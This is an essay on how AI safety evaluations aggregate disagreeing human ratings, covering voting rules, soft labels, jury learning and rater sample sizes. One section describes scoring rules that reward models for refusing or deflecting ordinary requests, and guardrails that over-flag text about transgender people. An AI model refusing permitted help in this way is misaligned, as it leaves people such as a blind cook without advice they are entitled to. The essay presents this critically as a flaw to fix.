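| Scoring for a particular user | Harmful for a blind user | People for whom ordinary advice is risky | A single score for everyone |

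A vote is a strange way to settle this case, because whether the advice leads people to burn themselves is a question of fact. The team could respond to the two objections by testing the advice. It can't run such a test when raters disagree about whether a response is pitying, so the choice of rule matters more in those cases.

### Minorities under different voting rules

A majority vote keeps one person's misclick or misreading from deciding a label. It also tends to make labels look more reliable. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models generally agreed more closely with the majority label of three human coders than with the coders individually. The paper adds that the majority label isn't necessarily more accurate, because the vote may have overridden a reasonable minority reading.

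Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, compared voting rules using data from 16,221 Americans, who rated the toxicity of 102,463 online comments and judged whether each should be removed. They simulated panels of reviewers and calculated how much of the toxicity each group perceived would disappear after a panel removed comments. The table shows the gap in protection between a minority and a majority, in percentage points. A negative number means that the minority got less protection.

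| Rule for removing a comment | Lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) users compared with others, when 10% and 90% of reviewers are LGB | Black users compared with White users, when 10% and 90% of reviewers are Black |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five reviewers agree | −5.9 and +2.9 | −5.7 and +4.8 |
| Four of five agree | −2.7 and +0.8 | −2.8 and +1.7 |
| Any one of five objects | −13.8 and +18.6 | −11.7 and +20.5 |

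When few reviewers came from the minority, letting any reviewer remove a comment more than doubled the gap that a majority vote produced, even though the rule is supposed to protect minorities. This is probably because most of the people who could use the rule belonged to the majority, so it mainly removed what they disliked. The table shows only gaps, and minority users may still have been better protected than under a majority vote because the rule removes more comments overall. But such a rule would not have caught the hot-pan advice if neither blind rater had been on the panel.

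Making panels proportional to the population didn't close the gaps either. Under the three-of-five rule, Black users were less protected than White users until Black people made up roughly 60% of reviewers, and LGB users were less protected than others until LGB people made up roughly 70%.

The definition of protection may partly explain this. Support for removal rose less steeply with toxicity ratings among Black respondents than among White respondents, and less steeply among LGB respondents than among others. Some people apparently find a comment toxic but still want it to stay up, and the simulation counts them as unprotected. An evaluation team can avoid this problem by asking "Is this harmful?" and "Should the model have said something else?" as separate questions.

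Most respondents rated only a small share of the comments, so Chen and Lee used a model to estimate the missing ratings. On the most toxic comments, its estimates recovered 69% to 81% of the real differences between groups. The true effects of the three rules could therefore differ somewhat from those in the table.

### How an any-rater rule can reward refusals

A rule that counts a response as harmful if any rater flags it gets stricter as the panel grows, even if nobody's views change. Suppose each rater wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, independently of the others. A panel of five will flag about 23% of safe responses, and a panel of ten about 40%. A team that recruited more disabled raters to improve its test would therefore make every model look worse.

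The rule also gives developers a reason to make models avoid the subject. One rater may flag an answer because it ignores the user's blindness, and another may flag a different one because it brings up blindness unnecessarily. If either objection is enough, almost any real answer is risky. A model that tells the user to ask someone else may score better, although it leaves a blind person without cooking advice. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, acknowledge the same problem with their own harm scores, since a low score may mean that a model refused or deflected.

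The evidence that over-flagging affects marginalized groups is indirect. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined four filters that remove text before training and three "guardrail" models that block unsafe text during use. Among web sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of those mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two linguistics students reviewed a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the usual error rate may be lower.

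Stranisci and colleagues didn't study any-rater labels, and they link much of the flagging to lists of forbidden words. Still, their results show that when a system treats a mention of a group as a warning sign, it can remove ordinary text about the people it is supposed to protect.

A team can reduce this risk while keeping the protection of an any-rater rule. It could let any rater flag a response, then ask a second person with the relevant experience to confirm the problem. It could also count unhelpful refusals as harms. DisaBench already has a category for answers that get worse after a user mentions a disability, which would cover a refusal to explain how to fry an egg.

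### Keeping the disagreement in the score

A soft label records the share of raters who chose each answer. The hot-pan advice would be labeled 20% harmful and 80% safe. If DisaBench counted each disputed response as half harmful, its overall harm rate would be 26.4%.

Teams can also score an automated judge against soft labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in which entrants predicted either the distribution of labels or each annotator's label. According to *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), the organizers scored predicted distributions on yes/no questions by Manhattan distance, the sum of the differences between predicted and actual shares. For the hot-pan advice, which 20% of raters called harmful, a judge that predicted 40% would be 0.2 too high on "harmful" and 0.2 too low on "safe", a distance of 0.4. A judge that ignored the blind raters and predicted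 0% would also have a distance of 0.4. Overestimating a minority's objection and missing it completely can therefore get the same score, which may not be what a safety team wants.

*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that language models could effectively predict particular annotators' labels from examples of their earlier annotations. Combining these predictions gave competitive soft labels, which represent the distribution of annotators' answers.

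Another test was less encouraging. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) trained three versions of BERT, an old and fairly small language model, to sort posts into hate speech, offensive speech and normal speech. The first learned from majority labels and the second from soft labels. The third learned to predict the labels of 106 annotators separately, then averaged those predictions.

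| Version | Accuracy when annotators agreed | Accuracy when they disagreed | Confidence in its errors on posts split between "hate" and "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Separate annotators | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that training methods can't fix the problem and that teams should change how they collect labels, for example by using a graded scale of harm. But they seem to measure accuracy against the majority label even when annotators disagreed. A model that had learned the minority's view would score lower for it, so the test is unfair to methods meant to preserve that view. The judge's lower confidence on disputed responses is a more useful result, because teams can use it to decide which responses to send to people.

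Some rules fall between the average and the worst rating. Abhishek and colleagues had three language models judge each response and combined their scores with a formula that gives extra weight to high ones:

combined score = τ × log(average of e^(score/τ))

They set τ to 0.2, and a smaller value would bring the result closer to the highest score. If 1 means harmful and 0 means safe, the ten raters' average for the hot-pan advice is 0.2, but this formula gives 0.68. A single objection among ten raters would give 0.55. The formula therefore gives a lone objection extra weight without letting it decide the label, but it gives an expert's objection the same weight as a misclick.

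*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) combines three model judges differently, labelling requests and responses on five levels. It uses "safe" and "unsafe" only when all three judges agree, and three intermediate levels when they don't. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) takes the majority of three model judges but treats the size of its results as only approximate, because the judges often disagreed on open-ended prompts. Both approaches reflect uncertainty more honestly than a precise percentage from a single judge.

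None of these scores identifies who objected. Two blind raters and two raters who weren't paying attention would produce the same 20%. A team can fix this by reporting subgroups separately, which won't always give a higher harm rate. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared how members of targeted groups and outsiders rated the toxicity of the same content. Group members gave higher ratings than outsiders to content about Asian people, but lower ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women.

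The team should choose its subgroups before it sees the ratings, because any two people who object will have something in common. If exactly two of the ten raters objected at random, they would be the two blind raters one time in 45. A single case is therefore fairly convincing, but in a test with 450 such responses, the two blind raters would be the only ones to object about ten times by chance.

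### Assigning seats on a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed choosing openly whose views a classifier should follow. The method works in four steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label new text.
2. The team decides who should sit on the jury, for example six women and six men, with equal numbers from four racial groups.
3. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit these requirements and predicts their votes.
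4. It averages the votes of each jury and takes the median of those averages.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset would have produced by default. This changed 14% of the classifications. The result shows that the choice of jury affects classifications, but not that the new ones were better. Moderators, rather than the people the comments targeted, decided who would be represented on the juries.

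In the cooking example, a twelve-person jury that voted like the original raters would call the advice harmful if blind people held at least seven seats. Whoever assigns the seats can therefore decide the result. Gordon and colleagues present this as an advantage because a majority vote also favours some people, but nobody has to acknowledge it.

A jury also can't supply experience that the dataset lacks. If only two annotators are blind, all seven seats will go to copies of those two people. The jurors' votes are also predictions, and earlier studies found that demographic labels helped little in predicting individual ratings. However, *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that combinations of characteristics explain much more than single ones do.

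Newer methods predict annotators' judgments more accurately. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that its model significantly outperformed jury learning on a safety dataset with low agreement, and trained about twice as fast. Better predictions help a jury represent the annotators more accurately, but the team still has to choose the jury's members.

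### Discussing disputed responses, or dropping them

Discussion lets people learn something that a vote would hide. The eight sighted raters may not have thought about how a blind person would find the egg in the pan, and might change their minds once someone explained. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, cites disagreement of up to 71% about hate speech in conflict zones and says that only discussion among local experts can resolve such a gap, because they can supply context that a label leaves out. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), researchers used consultation and participatory design to find out why annotators disagreed, and reported that this helped annotators understand each other's perspectives.

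Discussion can also produce agreement for bad reasons. If seven people think a remark is kind and one finds it pitying, that person may give in to end an awkward conversation. A team can guard against this by recording everyone's label before and after the discussion. The later labels are probably better if people changed their labels after hearing a new fact, but the earlier ones are more useful if people changed them after hearing only how many others disagreed.

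Asking annotators to draw on their lived experience can increase disagreement among them. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), researchers prompted 60 annotators to do this and compared them with 44 others. The prompted group's harm ratings were higher on average (3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78) and more spread out. The researchers measured the spread with entropy, which on a five-point scale runs from 0 bits when everyone agrees to 2.32 when all five answers are equally common. Entropy was 2.05 bits in the prompted group, compared with 1.88 in the other. A team that judged annotators by how much they agreed would conclude that the prompting had made them worse.

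A team might prefer to drop items that raters disagree about. *SafeAtlas-VL* discarded image labels when two model judges disagreed, and Johnson and colleagues did much the same with disputed rubric criteria. But for disability-related harms, this tends to remove the cases that raters without the relevant experience would get wrong, which are a large part of the reason to involve disabled people.

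*SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, shows a better way to handle disputed items. Two rounds of review gave inconsistent results for 57 of its 1,500 questions. A senior researcher then removed the 21 that were faulty and kept the other 36, which were valid but ambiguous, adding a note in the data. A disability test could do the same if the person who decides which items are faulty has relevant experience or can consult someone who does.

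### Severe harms, preferences and particular users

Kim and colleagues suggest that future work should separate outputs that a model should never produce from those that are a matter of preference. For the first kind, one confirmed case of dangerous advice could count against a model no matter how many raters were unconcerned. For the second kind, such as the choice between "disabled people" and "people with disabilities", the team could report how opinion divides without calling either choice harmful.

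Separating harms from matters of preference would work well for clear cases, but somebody has to sort the rest. A psychiatric survivor might put forced treatment on the list of things a chatbot should never recommend, while many clinicians would strongly disagree. Raters who can't agree on whether pity is harmful may not agree on whether it is a matter of preference either. A short list of severe harms that nearly everyone accepts would be more useful than trying to sort everything.

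Some disagreements disappear once raters know who the user is. The eight sighted raters may have judged whether the advice was safe for people in general, and the two blind raters whether it was safe for themselves. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much information about the user changes a safety score. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about health and money that anyone might ask. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. A model judge then scored the same answers with and without the user's details.

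Without that information, the answers scored about 5 out of 7, or "safe". With it, they scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users and 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability. The pattern was the same for all three models and both subjects. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added personal details to the questions. This didn't fully close the gap, whether they chose details that users said they would share or details that professionals thought most relevant to safety.

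The size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers did not check the judge's scores against human ratings on a large scale. The scores may have depended more on signs of hardship in the profile than on real danger in the advice. The professionals also imagined the vulnerable users, and real people in those situations took no part in the scoring. The test would be stronger if such people wrote the profiles and rated some of the answers.

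User-specific scores can't remove disagreement among people in the same situation. Two blind cooks may still disagree about touching the side of a wok. A score for "a blind user" could also encourage developers to give every blind person the most cautious answer. Profiles need to include relevant details, such as how experienced the person is at cooking.

### How many raters are enough?

One blind person is enough to discover that hot-pan advice is dangerous, but estimating how many blind people would object takes many more. If opinion in the group is evenly divided and the team recruits at random, the 95% margin of error on the share who object is roughly:

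margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / number of raters)

The margin of error is about 20 percentage points for 25 raters and 10 points for 100. If 13 of 25 blind raters objected to a response, the share of all blind people who would object could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to almost three-quarters.

Four raters are too few to estimate a group's view reliably. Four people drawn at random from an evenly divided group will all agree one time in eight and split three to one half the time. If one person in five holds a view, there is a 41% chance that none of the four holds it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their four annotators can't represent the full range of disabled people's perspectives.

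Rating more responses doesn't solve this problem. DisaBench's more than one thousand individual labels give a good picture of what those four people think, but their habits influence every label. Real panels also aren't random samples, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) investigated how many ratings a team needs to tell two models apart. The study repeatedly resampled real ratings to simulate one model that matched human raters and another with 30% of its answers randomly altered. On the DICES safety conversations, most measures worked best with 40 to 100 raters per conversation, compared with the usual three to five.

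The best number of conversations and raters depended on how the models were compared. On DICES, comparing them by their most popular labels took 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters for each of 125 conversations. Comparing the full distribution of labels took only 1,000, with 100 raters for each of ten conversations. Ten conversations would cover very few kinds of harm, so a team can't simply copy the design with the fewest ratings. On a dataset of toxic comments, one rater per comment was often enough, which suggests that the DICES figures won't apply everywhere.

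Finding 40 blind raters for every response would be expensive. A team could have a few people rate everything and use the panel of 40 for disputed responses. For DisaBench, getting 40 ratings for each of the 143 disputed responses would take 5,720 ratings, compared with 21,000 for all 525 responses. The panel should also rate a random sample of the other responses, because two annotators can agree and both be wrong.

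Teams need to recruit from each subgroup separately. If one in ten disabled raters is blind, a team recruiting from disabled people in general would need about 250 raters to get 25 who are blind. It would be cheaper to recruit 25 blind people directly and then give their ratings the proper weight in any overall score.

### When the model has to give one answer

An evaluation can report several numbers for a divided group, even though a chatbot can't split a single answer in proportion to the raters' views. A results table could show how often all raters objected, how often at least one did, and the objection rates for subgroups that the team chose in advance. The company can then decide what to change, and outsiders can see whose objections it accepted.

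Training a model on disagreement is harder. Developers often average people's ratings into a single reward, which Jafari and colleagues describe as an arithmetic compromise between professional philosophies. A model trained on the average ratings of the two psychiatrists who disagreed about AI reminders might learn to include a vague disclaimer that neither asked for. Training on a separate prediction of each rater's scores avoids the compromise, but the developer still has to choose which predictions the model should follow.

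*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes three common goals for models that serve people with different values. A model can cover the range of reasonable views, adapt to a particular set of values, or reflect each view in proportion to its popularity. For the choice between "disabled person" and "person with a disability", adapting is clearly best, because the model can use whichever term the user does. Reflecting each term's popularity would mean switching between them at random, so users on both sides would regularly get the one they dislike.

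Adapting is a worse goal when users are asking for a judgement. The same paper warns that a model can represent many views across all its users while telling each person only what they already believe. It argues that disagreement should stay visible to the user when it matters. Describing the disagreement would be a distraction in an emergency, but if someone asks whether a sentence about a blind colleague is patronizing, a good answer might say that blind people disagree and explain why.

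The company also has to choose a default answer for users it knows nothing about. Sometimes it can find one that hardly anyone would object to. For example, a chatbot could tell a blind cook to use a timer and listen to the sizzling, so the company wouldn't have to decide when touching the pan is acceptable. Evaluators could look for such answers by asking raters who object to a response to write one they would accept, then showing it to the other raters.

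Referrals to crisis lines are a harder case because some people object to an automatic referral and others object when there isn't one. A company could let users choose in advance how they want a chatbot to respond in a crisis, much as some psychiatric patients write instructions for their future care. But few people would fill in such a form, and the rest would get the company's default.
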